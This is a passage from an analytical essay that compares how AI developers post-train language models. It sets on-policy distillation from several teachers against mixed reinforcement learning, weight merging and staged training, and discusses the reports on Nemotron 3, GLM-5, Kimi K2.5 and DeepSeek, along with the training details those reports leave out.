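Only the second part depends on π, and it is greatest when π equals π*. A mathematics specialist trained to exact convergence therefore becomes π* on mathematics prompts, and distilling from it moves the student towards π*. Mixed RL places the same mathematics prompt among coding and search prompts, but the optimum for that prompt is still π* if its reward, reference and β are unchanged. Mixed RL therefore minimises D(π ‖ π*), the same reverse KL that OPD minimises, applied to whole responses. Trace distillation without a filter uses the forward KL, which is also zero when π equals π*.

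The value of β matters a good deal. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20 per cent of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 0.5, correct answers get a weight of 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48 against 0.8 for wrong ones, so the ideal model is right about 65 per cent of the time. A converged specialist and a converged mixed run would both reach this rate. With β = 0.25, the rate would be about 93 per cent. Two developers who both describe "specialist RL followed by OPD" but use different values of β may therefore have targets that are further apart than those of two developers who share a value of β, where one uses OPD and the other uses mixed RL.

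The argument assumes that RL converges exactly, that the final model has enough capacity to match every specialist at once, and that the routes share their rewards, reference and β. In practice, developers stop training after a limited number of steps. Many also drop the penalty for moving away from the reference. Any model that always earns the top reward is then optimal, and the outcome depends on the path training took. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of attempts, which changes the effective reward. Specialists trained on their own SFT data do not share a reference. Improving mathematics may also change parameters that coding depends on, so a mixed run can stall at a compromise long before it reaches the optimum for each prompt.

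The two routes also train the model on different information. On a hard problem that the model never solves, RL gives it no useful signal, while a teacher's token-by-token feedback may still lead it to an answer. So even when the routes have the same target, they can differ greatly in how close they get to it and how much compute they use.

### Adding up the weights

Weight merging skips the training. If the specialists share a starting checkpoint θ_0, the developer can compute

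θ = θ_0 + λ Σ_i (θ_i − θ_0),

where θ_i are the weights of specialist i. Each difference in the sum is what that specialist's training changed. With λ = 1 the result contains every change in full, and with λ equal to one divided by the number of specialists it is simply their average. Plain averaging and what researchers call task arithmetic are therefore the same formula with different values of λ.

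The value of the coefficient makes a large difference. Ma and colleagues merged three specialists by averaging and by task arithmetic. On a scale where 0 is the student before consolidation and 1 is the level of the specialists, averaging scored 0.328 and task arithmetic scored 0.857. A technical report's claim that "weight merging performed poorly" therefore means little unless the report also gives the coefficient.

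Merging has also become a common way to prepare a student for distillation. In *Branch and Consolidate*, a study from the company Kuaishou, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) averaged the original student with six specialists and used the result as the starting point for MOPD. The averaged model was mediocre, but its preferred next tokens overlapped more with the specialists' than the original student's did, which made the specialists' feedback easier to use. The OvisOCR3 developers also started from a merged model. *P²-MOPD* (2026) adjusted the merging coefficients during distillation, together with the student's own weights, and passed the final average score of ordinary MOPD in half the training steps. Recipes like these combine merging and distillation, so neither name alone describes them.

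### Comparing the routes in experiments

Few developers have tested the alternatives against each other. Ma and colleagues ran the most direct test. They gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model general SFT, then trained RL specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, and combined the skills in several ways. The table uses the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Mean |
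|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPD | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.937 |
| Mixed RL | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.882 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.857 |
| Trace distillation | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.824 |
| Staged RL, one domain after another | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.775 |
| Weight averaging | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.328 |

MOPD ranked first and was the most even across domains, but its lead over mixed RL is small. More than half of that lead comes from software engineering, where MOPD solved 50.4 per cent of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and mixed RL solved 48.8 per cent. The gap is eight tasks, and the researchers ran each task only once, so chance could easily have produced it. Staged RL fell much further behind in mathematics, as did trace distillation in software engineering.

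Ma and colleagues also describe MOPD as far more sample-efficient than mixed RL, because it reached the specialists' level in instruction following and software engineering after about 25,000 to 30,000 samples per domain, while mixed RL needed 150,000 to 180,000. But those figures exclude the 150,000 to 175,000 samples used to train each specialist, so a developer starting from nothing would use more samples with MOPD than with mixed RL. The saving is real for a developer who already has the specialists, or who wants several teams to work in parallel.

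In a second round, the researchers trained new mathematics and instruction-following specialists from the consolidated model and distilled again, which raised the mean from 0.937 to 0.986.

NVIDIA used two rounds for Nemotron 3 Ultra as well, on a much larger scale and with more than ten teachers. It did not have to choose between mixed RL and distillation, because the student had been through mixed RL in all areas before MOPD began. NVIDIA's reason for adding specialists was that with so many kinds of task, each contributed only a few samples to any one batch. Its results give the share of the gap between student and teacher that the two rounds closed:

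| Benchmark | Student before | After two rounds | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| GDPVal (professional work) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| IMOAnswerBench (mathematics) | 84.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 51% |
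| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

The percentages can mislead, because a small change in score looks large when the gap between student and teacher is small. On Terminal Bench, for example, 173 per cent means that the student finished only four points ahead of its teacher. Still, MOPD clearly passed on tool use and other agentic skills well, and difficult reasoning badly.

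NVIDIA attributes the difference to how the teachers were made. Its teams developed the student and teachers in parallel, and many teachers had their own SFT data. Those teachers reason in a style the student rarely produces, so they have to score text unlike what they would write, and their scores become unreliable. To fix this, NVIDIA added a warm-up, in which the student gets a light round of SFT on data from the teachers' training. MOPD raised the BrowseComp score from 31.0 to only 33.0 without the warm-up, but to 44.4 with it. On GDPVal, the score was 35.3 without the warm-up and 46.7 with it.

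Much of the gain reported under "MOPD" depended on an SFT warm-up. NVIDIA does not report a score after the warm-up alone, so it is unclear how much distillation added. On Humanity's Last Exam, the warm-up made little difference. The reasoning teacher had learned from a large set of solutions written by another company's model, and NVIDIA suspects that a light warm-up could not give the student abilities that came from so much new text.

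### Teachers that stay close and teachers that drift

Other experiments support this. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a much larger Qwen3 model from outside the training line, the student did worse at mathematics than it had with the weaker specialist. At the start of training, the reverse KL per token was about 0.19 with the outside teacher and 0.04 with the specialist. The choice of loss had made little difference before, but it mattered greatly with the outside teacher. The sampled version left the student's mathematics roughly where it had started, while top-k distillation reduced its scores on two competition tests to below 1 per cent.

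In *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), a study with five domains, MOPD recovered the skills of a finance teacher trained by RL but struggled to recover those of tool-use and medical teachers trained by SFT. RL tends to adjust what a model already does, whereas SFT on new text can change its behavior much more. Results for MiMo-V2-Flash fit this pattern. Of the twelve benchmarks for which Xiaomi lists a best teacher, only BrowseComp had one trained by SFT, and there the student closed less than a third of the gap to its teacher, scoring 45.4 against 51.7. On all six benchmarks with an RL-trained teacher, the student came within a point of the teacher or passed it.

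Ma and colleagues also report results for MiMo-V2-Flash, but only for benchmarks with RL-trained teachers, as they state in the caption. They conclude that the student matches or beats its teacher on most benchmarks. Xiaomi's longer list also supports that conclusion, but it includes the weakest result, which the shorter list omits.

The specialists in *Branch and Consolidate* were trained with large-scale SFT as well as RL, and the ranking of methods changed. Ordinary MOPD recovered only 30.0 per cent of the specialists' average gain. TIES, a weight-merging method that resolves conflicts between the specialists' changes, recovered 42.3 per cent, and trace distillation recovered 10.7 per cent. MOPD from a merged starting point, with selected prompts and a few other additions, recovered 91.3 per cent, and a short refinement stage raised this to 97.0 per cent.

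These percentages reflect small differences in score. The specialists were on average only 3.6 points better than the student, so TIES beat ordinary MOPD by less than half a point. Four of the six skill areas also rely on Kuaishou's private benchmarks. The full recipe's 2.4-point lead over ordinary MOPD is more convincing. Together with NVIDIA's results, it suggests that the label "MOPD" is a weaker predictor of the outcome than how the developer trained the teachers and prepared the student.

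### Skills outside the training prompts

All these results come from benchmarks in the areas that the teachers taught. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems and evaluated it not only on similar problems but also on much harder competition problems. With OPD and MOPD, the students reached 96 to 103 per cent of their teachers' scores on the similar problems, but on the harder ones they scored 2 to 16 per cent below the model they started from.

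Averaged over several combinations of training data, mixed RL lost 15.7 points on the harder problems, while MOPD lost 11.2. In theory the two methods may share a target for each training prompt, but this doesn't guarantee that the models will behave the same way on other prompts, where they evidently diverged. OPD also changed the weights less than RL did, which may be why it caused less forgetting, though the researchers have not shown a causal link.

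They also tested tasks that need two skills together. After MOPD with a coding teacher and a long-document teacher, the student improved at each skill separately. But on questions about code in very long inputs, it scored 44, the same as before training. Mixed RL reached 46, and the better teacher scored 58. A report that lists only one benchmark per specialist would make this consolidation look successful.

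The choice of prompts caused part of the problem. When the researchers used a stronger teacher and replaced a tenth of the simple mathematics problems with more varied ones, the student finished with higher scores than it started with on all five mathematics benchmarks. Commercial developers train on far more varied prompts than the researchers used, so the damage to their models is probably smaller than this study measured. The researchers also did little to tune MOPD or mixed RL.

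Mixed RL should outperform distillation in some cases, because a distilled student copies its teacher's mistakes, whereas an RL reward can penalise a wrong answer whichever model gave it. Wang and colleagues built a small arithmetic task in which students trained with MOPD levelled off at around 80 to 90 per cent accuracy, and a model trained with mixed RL later overtook them. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) responds to this limit by running mixed RL after MOPD, on the same prompts. DeepSeek uses the opposite order for V4, training each specialist with RL and distilling last. There is little comparative evidence for either order. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the developers who distil all specialists together have not compared this, at an equal training budget, with distilling across successive stages as GLM-5's developers do.

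### Names that mislead

"Self-distillation" is perhaps the least informative name in use, because it refers to different methods in different reports. In StepFun's recipe for Step 3.5 Flash, it means trace distillation, in which a single general model learns from text written by the company's own specialists. For Composer 2.5, a coding model from the software company Cursor, the teacher and student have the same weights, but the teacher's prompt includes a hint. Training moves the probabilities the model produces without the hint towards those it produces with the hint. This corrects particular mistakes inside a rollout and does not combine any specialists.

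A "self-teacher" is a copy of the student from before distillation, used mainly to preserve existing skills, so counting it as a specialist would be a mistake. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA used the student's checkpoint from before MOPD as the teacher in areas that no specialist covered. Xiaomi marks such cases "Self" in its results for MiMo-V2-Flash. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives a "self-anchor" a 10 per cent share of one mixture of teachers. Liang and colleagues use a frozen copy of the merged model from which distillation starts to keep the student from drifting too far.

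A method can be called distillation even if it involves no training. In *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) combine a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist without any training updates. They record the inputs to each layer of a specialist as it processes its own answers, then solve directly for the weights that best reproduce both specialists' outputs on those inputs. The result is a weight merge informed by data, and its average score across seven benchmarks was higher than either specialist's. The method is on-policy in an unusual sense, since in the main version the answers come from the specialists rather than the student.

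One procedure can also go by several names. DeepSeek calls its method "multi-teacher On-Policy Distillation" and shortens this to OPD, so a search of the V4 report for "MOPD" would miss it. DeepSeek cites a 2024 paper by Gu and colleagues and a 2025 article from the company Thinking Machines Lab for the idea. Ma and colleagues describe earlier on-policy distillation as limited to one teacher and one domain, and Xiaomi presented the version with several teachers as new in its MiMo-V2-Flash report. DeepSeek's reference list does not include that report.

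Citations are therefore a poor guide to which recipes are alike. Readers who follow V4's citations would find two works on distillation with a single teacher and miss the most similar published recipe, Xiaomi's. The omission does not show that DeepSeek took the method from Xiaomi without credit, since Xiaomi cites the same two works and using several teachers is a natural step for a company that had already trained specialists for V3.2. *MOPD-Router* (2026) groups MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5 together as users of MOPD. This grouping shows the resemblance but hides that GLM-5's teachers come from successive stages of one training process, while the other models' teachers were trained in parallel.

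## Reinforcement learning stages and the diagrams that present them

How much GLM-5's recipe resembles the others depends partly on what counts as a stage. Some developers draw a new box in their diagrams for every change of data, while others put several quite different runs in one box.

### What changes between stages

At a stage boundary, the developer usually changes at least one of five things:

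- The starting checkpoint. A new run may continue from the last checkpoint or go back to an earlier one.
- The prompts, for example from mathematics problems to software tasks.
- The reward, for example from automatic tests to a reward model.
- The context length, which limits how much text a rollout can contain.
- The optimiser state. The optimiser is the procedure that turns each batch into an update, and it keeps running averages of past updates. A developer can carry these averages over or discard them.

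None of these is enough to define a stage by itself. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA raised the maximum rollout length from about 49,000 to 64,000 tokens during one RL stage. According to *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu reset the optimiser during agentic RL every time it sent new weights to the machines that generate rollouts. Zhipu presents agentic RL as a single stage, which would be split into a great many if each reset counted as a boundary.

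Rewards can also change repeatedly within a run. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduces Toggle, a method that switches between two rewards every m updates. In one phase, correct answers to problems the model already solves fairly often earn their reward only if they stay within a token budget. In the other phase, the model can write up to the maximum length. Moonshot alternates the two because models trained only on tight budgets made poor use of extra tokens later. If m were 50, a run of 1,000 updates would have 20 phases, but a diagram would be unlikely to show each one as a separate box.

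A stage can be defined more practically as a stretch of training that starts from a particular checkpoint and keeps broadly the same tasks and kind of reward. "Broadly" leaves room for judgement, especially when the data change gradually. Suppose a run lasts 300 updates, and the share of coding prompts rises steadily from 20 to 80 per cent, with mathematics making up the rest. Coding averages 30 per cent over the first hundred updates, 50 over the second and 70 over the third. The developer could draw one box labelled "RL with a changing mixture", or three labelled "mostly mathematics", "balanced" and "mostly coding".

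A second developer might run three stages, with coding prompts fixed at 30, 50 and 70 per cent of the mixture. In each third of training, both models would see the same number of coding prompts, and their mixtures would never differ by more than ten percentage points. Yet the first developer's diagram could show one box and the second's three. Reflection's single run for Beam, in which the task mixture changes, is a published example of the first style.

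### Nemotron 3 Super has three to six stages

NVIDIA's post-training chapter on Nemotron 3 Super opens with three RL stages: RL with verifiable rewards on many tasks, RL on software engineering, and RLHF. A list later in the chapter adds a fourth stage, which trains only the part of the model that drafts several tokens ahead to speed up generation, and uses an ordinary prediction loss rather than RL. On Interconnects, Timbers described five rounds, three of them with verifiable rewards. The diagram on NVIDIA's documentation page *Stage 2* has six boxes because it also splits software engineering in two. The boxes come in three colours, so a reader can count either three stages or six.

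The six boxes are not equally distinct. NVIDIA's *Multi-Environment RLVR (Stages 1.1–1.3)* explains that the first three share one configuration file and differ only in their data. The settings change much more at the later boundaries:

| Setting | First three boxes | Software 1 | Software 2 | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per update | 256 | 64 | 16 | 128 |
| Attempts per prompt | 16 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
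| Maximum length, in tokens | 65K | 131K | 196K | 49K |
| Learning rate | 0.000003 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| KL penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |

These settings come from a public version of the recipe that uses only part of the original data, so they may not match the original run exactly. But NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super*, a separate training guide, also lists six RL stages for the model.

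The two software stages also train the model differently. In the first, the model practises individual turns taken from recorded expert attempts. In the second, it works through whole tasks in an isolated environment. The technical report presents software engineering as one stage and so omits the boundary between them, which matters more than the two boundaries between the first three boxes in the documentation.

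NVIDIA trained on software engineering in a separate stage mainly because software engineering rollouts are long and slow and would hold up training on shorter tasks. The stage names make RLHF look more distinct from the earlier training than it is. NVIDIA had already used its preference-based reward model throughout the stage it calls "RL from Verifiable Rewards", and RLHF then used only that kind of reward.

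A few months earlier, NVIDIA had written in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) that it trained the Nemotron 3 models on all the tasks simultaneously, unlike its previous models, which had separate training stages for different tasks. For Super, that is accurate for the first RL stage but not for the two that followed.

### How Nemotron 3 Ultra rearranged the stages

For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA replaced this sequence with a single mixed RL stage followed by two rounds of MOPD. Timbers found the new recipe conceptually simpler, and the student's path is easier to draw, but much of the staging has moved into the teachers' training. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the software-engineering teacher went through SFT, then RL on single steps and RL on whole tasks. These two RL stages correspond closely to Super's two software stages. The chat teacher went through several rounds of RLHF, which had been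 Super's last RL stage.

Some of the teachers were also trained in sequence. The competitive-programming teacher started from the finished reasoning teacher, which had already been trained with SFT and RL. A diagram of every training run behind Ultra would therefore have far more boxes than Super's diagram.

Even identical settings can look different in the two descriptions. The software teacher's limit of 192K tokens is probably the same as the 196K in Super's documentation, since 192 × 1,024 is 196,608. Similarly, NVIDIA starts the mixed stage at 49K tokens for Super and 48K for Ultra, which are probably the same number, since 48 × 1,024 is 49,152.

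*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes two models with different post-training recipes. NVIDIA kept RL followed by MOPD for Nemotron 3.5 Super, but Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has no MOPD stage. Diagrams of the two recipes should therefore differ, even though one report covers both.

### The GLM-5 recipe in order

Zhipu and Tsinghua University describe GLM-5's post-training as a sequence that begins with SFT on conversation, reasoning, coding and agentic tasks, with inputs of up to 202,752 tokens. Some recorded attempts in the training data contain mistakes. The developers keep these in the text but exclude them from the loss, so the model can learn to correct errors without learning to make them.

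The next stage, reasoning RL, mixes mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools in roughly equal shares, so it is itself a form of mixed RL. A rollout's reward depends only on whether its result is correct. The model writes 32 answers to each problem, and every update uses answers from its current version. Zhipu reports steady gains in all four domains.

In agentic RL, the model works on software, terminal and search tasks. The software tasks come from more than 10,000 real cases. Rollouts can take so long that waiting for each batch to finish would leave many processors idle, so generation and training run independently. Some rollouts therefore come from older versions of the model. Zhipu discards any that are too old, as well as those that failed because the test environment crashed.

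General RL then improves correctness, conversational tone and performance on tasks such as writing and translation. Its rewards come from fixed rules and two kinds of reward model. Zhipu also includes answers by skilled human writers as examples of style, because training only on model-written answers tends to make the model verbose and formulaic.

The last step is on-policy cross-stage distillation. GLM-5 answers prompts from the earlier stages, and the final checkpoints from those stages act as teachers, scoring each token. The advantage is calculated as in the sampled form of OPD. Since the teacher provides the comparison, the model no longer has to write a group of answers to each prompt. Zhipu reduces the group size from 32 to 1 and raises the batch size from 32 to 1,024.

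The developers do not make it entirely clear which checkpoints are teachers. They refer to the final checkpoints of "the preceding training stages", which should include agentic RL. But the skills they list for recovery are only those from SFT, reasoning RL and general RL. If the student starts from the end of general RL, the general RL teacher is initially identical to it, so the advantage is zero for every token. That teacher would at first only keep the student from changing, much like the self-teachers in NVIDIA's recipes.

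The timing of cross-stage distillation is also unclear. *GLM-5* says in its introduction that the developers used it "throughout this process", but the post-training chapter calls it the "final stage". A reader who relied on the introduction might draw a distillation step after each RL stage, while the chapter supports only one at the end.

### Whether GLM-5 uses on-policy distillation

On Interconnects, Lambert said of Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 that "there's not this on-policy distillation". The slides by Lambert and Timbers list GLM-5's stages as SFT followed by reasoning, agentic and general RL. But in a July article on Hugging Face, Sergio Paniego listed GLM-5 among the models that use on-policy distillation and wrote that Zhipu applied it across training stages rather than across domains.

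Paniego is right that GLM-5 uses on-policy distillation. Zhipu describes the step that way and gives the formula. If Lambert meant that GLM-5 has no on-policy distillation, the report contradicts him. But he had just been discussing recipes that train several specialists in parallel and then distil them into one model, so by "this" on-policy distillation he may well have meant that design, which GLM-5's final stage does not have.

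The slides also contain some evidence for Paniego's classification. The caption to the GLM-5 diagram ends with "General RL with cross-stage distillation", although the list below it stops at general RL. To a reader skimming the caption, distillation looks like a feature of general RL rather than a further stage. The step is also easy to miss in the report, which has only two short paragraphs and a formula on distillation, compared with several pages on agentic training. A reader searching for "MOPD" or "multi-teacher" would not find it because the report calls it "cross-stage distillation".

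Timbers's claim that GLM-5 has a specialist stage also has some support. In the passage on SFT, Zhipu says it improved the data with "expert reinforcement learning" and rejection sampling. This most likely means that separately trained specialists generated some of the examples. If so, GLM-5's recipe includes specialists, a series of RL stages and OPD from several teachers, and each reader emphasised a different part.

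Zhipu could accurately have drawn the recipe as a set of teachers followed by multi-teacher distillation. It would then look much more like Ultra's, except that each new GLM-5 teacher builds on the previous one, while teachers trained in parallel develop independently. Agentic RL can therefore build on skills from reasoning RL, but it cannot start until reasoning RL has finished. The student also descends directly from its teachers, which probably makes its text more like theirs and reduces the mismatch that NVIDIA found with teachers trained on different SFT data.

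As Lambert said earlier in the conversation, "there's a debate on how we draw it".

### What "joint" means for Kimi K2.5

On the slides, Kimi K2.5's post-training has two stages, text-only SFT and joint RL on text and images. Moonshot's own account includes more parts but doesn't put all of them in order.

The SFT examples contain no images. They come from K2, K2 Thinking and what Moonshot calls in-house expert models. The model learns to work on images by writing Python code instead of using special image tools. Moonshot calls this zero-vision SFT. In early experiments, Moonshot found that adding image examples made the model much worse at visual agentic tasks, and suspects the cause was a lack of good enough image data. The text-only approach probably works because the base model had already learned from text and images together.

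After SFT, the model still sometimes ignored images, so Moonshot ran RL on tasks that require them: locating and counting objects, reading charts and documents, and solving science and mathematics problems that depend on diagrams. It then fine-tuned the model on successful attempts to prepare for "subsequent joint RL stages". This looks like a sequence of SFT, visual RL, more SFT and at least two joint RL stages. But elsewhere Moonshot says its findings from visual RL led it to adopt joint RL, so visual RL may have been an experiment rather than a step in training the released model.

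The joint stage mixes text and image prompts, and Moonshot organises it by ability, such as knowledge, reasoning, coding and agentic work. "Joint" here means that text and images were trained together. Moonshot could still have used the word if it had trained reasoning first and agentic skills later, with both kinds of prompts each time. So GLM-5's "sequential" RL and K2.5's "joint" RL are not necessarily different, because Zhipu's word refers to abilities and Moonshot's refers to types of input.

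Moonshot also used RL to train the model to divide work among several copies, a system it calls Agent Swarm. A coordinating model learns to assign tasks, while the subagents that carry them out are earlier checkpoints whose weights do not change. The reward is

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf,

where the three terms reward starting subagents, completing their tasks and getting the overall task right. Moonshot gradually lowers λ₁ and λ₂ to zero. The model is first encouraged to divide work at all, and by the end only the result counts. It also trains with small subagents first and replaces them with larger ones later. A developer could present this as a single stage or as two or three. Moonshot describes Agent Swarm and joint RL as using the same algorithm but doesn't state which came first.

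### When the order of training matters

Many boundaries between stages are matters of presentation, but training on sets of tasks one after another can produce a different model than training on them together. As a toy example, suppose a model has a single adjustable number x, its error in mathematics is x², and its error in coding is (x − 1)². Training equally on both leads to x = 0.5, with an error of 0.25 on each. Training to convergence first on mathematics and then on coding leads to x = 1, with an error of 1 in mathematics and 0 in coding.

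The length of the second stage also matters. If the developer stops coding training when x reaches 0.5, the result is the same as with the mixture. Real models have billions of adjustable numbers, which can often be set to values that suit both tasks, but training on coding prompts alone does not particularly favour those values.

Developers report this kind of forgetting. Zhipu says it uses cross-stage distillation because earlier skills are gradually lost, though the section on distillation has no before-and-after scores. NVIDIA found that training Super in one environment at a time caused severe regressions on other benchmarks, while training in all 21 environments together gave stable gains. The weak mathematics result for staged RL in the experiment by Ma and colleagues fits this pattern.

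A later stage can improve earlier skills instead of damaging them. Visual RL raised K2.5's scores on three text-only benchmarks, including from 84.3 to 86.4 on the science test GPQA-Diamond. NVIDIA trained Ultra's reasoning teacher with SFT and then with RL on subjects such as humanities and sociology, and the model also improved in mathematics, code and science. The later tasks may have depended on many of the same skills as the earlier ones.

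The number of boxes in a diagram matters less than whether later stages still include earlier tasks and whether the developer restores any lost skills afterward. The first three boxes for Super each contain a broad mixture of tasks, so dividing them differently might change little. The next two contain only software engineering, so the model could lose other skills during those stages. GLM-5's move from reasoning to agentic RL carries a similar risk, so its final distillation belongs in any summary of the recipe.

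### What reports are organised around

*GLM-5* is organised mainly by stages, which makes the order of training easy to follow. Inputs from outside a stage, such as the specialists that seem to have helped produce the SFT data, are harder to see. *Kimi K2.5* describes its two main innovations, joint training and Agent Swarm, before the full training sequence. Its table of training stages, with token counts and sequence lengths, covers only pre-training.

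NVIDIA organises most of its post-training account of Ultra around teachers. Lambert called it "mostly a list of like methods to create a teacher". The mixed RL stage before MOPD gets only two paragraphs, although the benchmark results suggest that it was very important:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After mixed RL | After two MOPD rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TauBench Telecom (customer service with tools) | 55.7 | 82.7 | 92.9 |
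| OmniScience (avoiding invented answers) | 4.8 | 46.3 | 78.7 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 62.3 | 78.4 | 81.7 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 44.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.7 |
| GDPVal (professional work) | 23.2 | 28.9 | 46.7 |

Mixed RL raised the score by more points than the two rounds of MOPD combined on eight of NVIDIA's eleven benchmarks. The comparison somewhat favours mixed RL, which came first and had more room for improvement, but the gains counted for MOPD also include those from the SFT warm-up before it. Readers who judge the stages by how much space NVIDIA gives them would probably underestimate mixed RL.

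Xiaomi's account of MiMo-V2-Flash centres on a loss function, MOPD. This makes the recipe easy to compare with others that use the same loss, but it draws attention away from the teachers. The slides show the training of about six teachers as a single stage that uses "older style post-training recipes". Lambert expected each teacher's recipe to resemble DeepSeek-R1's, which was itself complicated. If he is right, one box in the MiMo diagram represents several recipes, each similar to the one that took up R1's whole diagram.

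NVIDIA instead organises its SFT section for Super by dataset, explaining for instance how several models generated 279,116 customer-service conversations in 838 domains. Another developer could learn a lot from this about building similar data, but the list doesn't show when the model saw each dataset. In a separate passage, NVIDIA explains that it split SFT into two stages because a single stage made the model worse at giving short answers to long inputs. The first stage gave every token equal weight, so long answers dominated. The second gave every conversation equal weight, reused 85 per cent of the first stage's data mixture and added new examples of up to 512,000 tokens.

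## Data mixtures, filters and settings that reports leave out

Two recipes can have the same steps in the same order and still produce quite different models, because the name of a step leaves most of the training unspecified. Someone who wanted to repeat an RL or distillation step would need at least the following:

- The share of each domain, and whether the developer measured it in prompts or in tokens.
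- The sources of the prompts.
- The difficulty filter, which decides which prompts are too easy or too hard to keep.
- The reward, including the weights of its parts.
- The sampling temperature, which controls how varied the rollouts are.
- The maximum length of a rollout, and what happens to rollouts that reach it.
- The number of prompts per update and rollouts per prompt, the learning rate and any limits on the size of an update.
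- The number of updates and the compute they took.

All these details except the prompts and the rewards would fit on half a page. The table shows how much of this information three developers include in their accounts of post-training.

| Quantity | DeepSeek, on V4 | *GLM-5* | *Kimi K2.5* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain shares | A weight for each teacher, without values | "Roughly balanced" over four domains in reasoning RL | Not given |
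| Prompt sources | Not named | Several public datasets, plus outside vendors | Types of task only |
| Difficulty filter | Not described | Described, with the models used | Threshold not given |
| Rewards | Rules, tests and rubrics | Rules and two kinds of reward model | Rules, reward models and formulas for visual tasks |
| Temperature in RL | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Length limit in RL | Differs by reasoning mode, without values | Not given | A budget for each problem, without values |
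| Rollouts per prompt | Refers to earlier reports | 32 in reasoning RL | A letter, K |
| Updates and compute | Not given | Not given | Type of GPU only |

Zhipu is the most specific of the three. Besides the batch settings, it gives the limits on how far one update can change a token's probability. It also discards tokens whose probabilities differ by more than a factor of two between its training software and its text-generation software.

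DeepSeek describes its RL settings as "closely aligned with our prior research" and cites two earlier reports. Readers can look up the old values but can't tell which ones DeepSeek changed. Moonshot prints complete formulas in *Kimi K2.5* but leaves their constants as letters. Toggle, for example, sets the token budget for a problem at the ρ-th percentile of the lengths of the model's correct answers. If five correct answers have 4,000, 6,000, 8,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, the budget is 8,000 with ρ at 50 and about 16,000 with ρ at 90. Moonshot reports that Toggle cut output by 25 to 30 per cent with little loss of performance, but another developer would have to search for the ρ that does this.

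For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA gives length limits for the mixed RL stage and the software-engineering teacher. It also publishes the model's benchmark scores from after each main stage, so anyone repeating the recipe can see at which stage their model starts to score lower than NVIDIA's.

Developers often describe evaluation settings more precisely than training settings, and the two are easy to confuse. DeepSeek evaluated V4's three reasoning modes at a temperature of 1.0, with context windows of 8K, 128K and 384K tokens. Moonshot's temperature of 1.0 and Zhipu's limit of 131,072 tokens on reasoning tasks are also evaluation settings.

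### What the missing details can cost

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case. In *DAPO* (2025), Yu, Zhang and colleagues, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, complained that R1's report concealed key details and that other groups were struggling to reproduce its results. They ran plain GRPO on the base model Qwen2.5-32B and scored 30 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek had reported 47 for RL on a base model of the same family and size. Yu and colleagues then made four changes, one of them in two parts, and reached 50:

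| Setup, with each row adding to the one above | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore rollouts that hit the length limit | 36 |
| Allow larger increases in a token's probability | 38 |
| Penalise rollouts gradually as they near the limit | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight in the loss | 42 |
| Replace prompts on which all rollouts succeed or all fail | 50 |

A developer could accurately describe both the first row and the last as "RL with GRPO". The rows show that an outsider can follow the published algorithm and still end up 17 points short of DeepSeek's score. They don't isolate the effect of each change, since adding the changes in a different order could have produced different gains. They also don't show what DeepSeek did, and its run included code and science problems as well as mathematics.

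Some of these details have since become easier to find. For example, Zhipu reports in *GLM-5* that it limits probability changes to 0.2 downwards and 0.28 upwards, the same limits as in *DAPO*.

Not every omission is equally serious. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing RL choices, including recipes modelled on those of DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and MiniMax. They fitted each run with a curve,

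R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is compute, R_0 is the initial score, A is the ceiling that the run approaches, C_mid is the compute at which it has made half its gain, and B sets how steeply it rises.

A recipe with a lower ceiling can look better in a short test. Suppose two recipes start at 0.20 and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and makes half its gain in 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.60 but takes 4,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. After 1,000 hours, the first scores 0.35 and the second 0.28. They have the same score at 8,000 hours, and by 16,000 the second is ahead, with 0.52 against 0.48.

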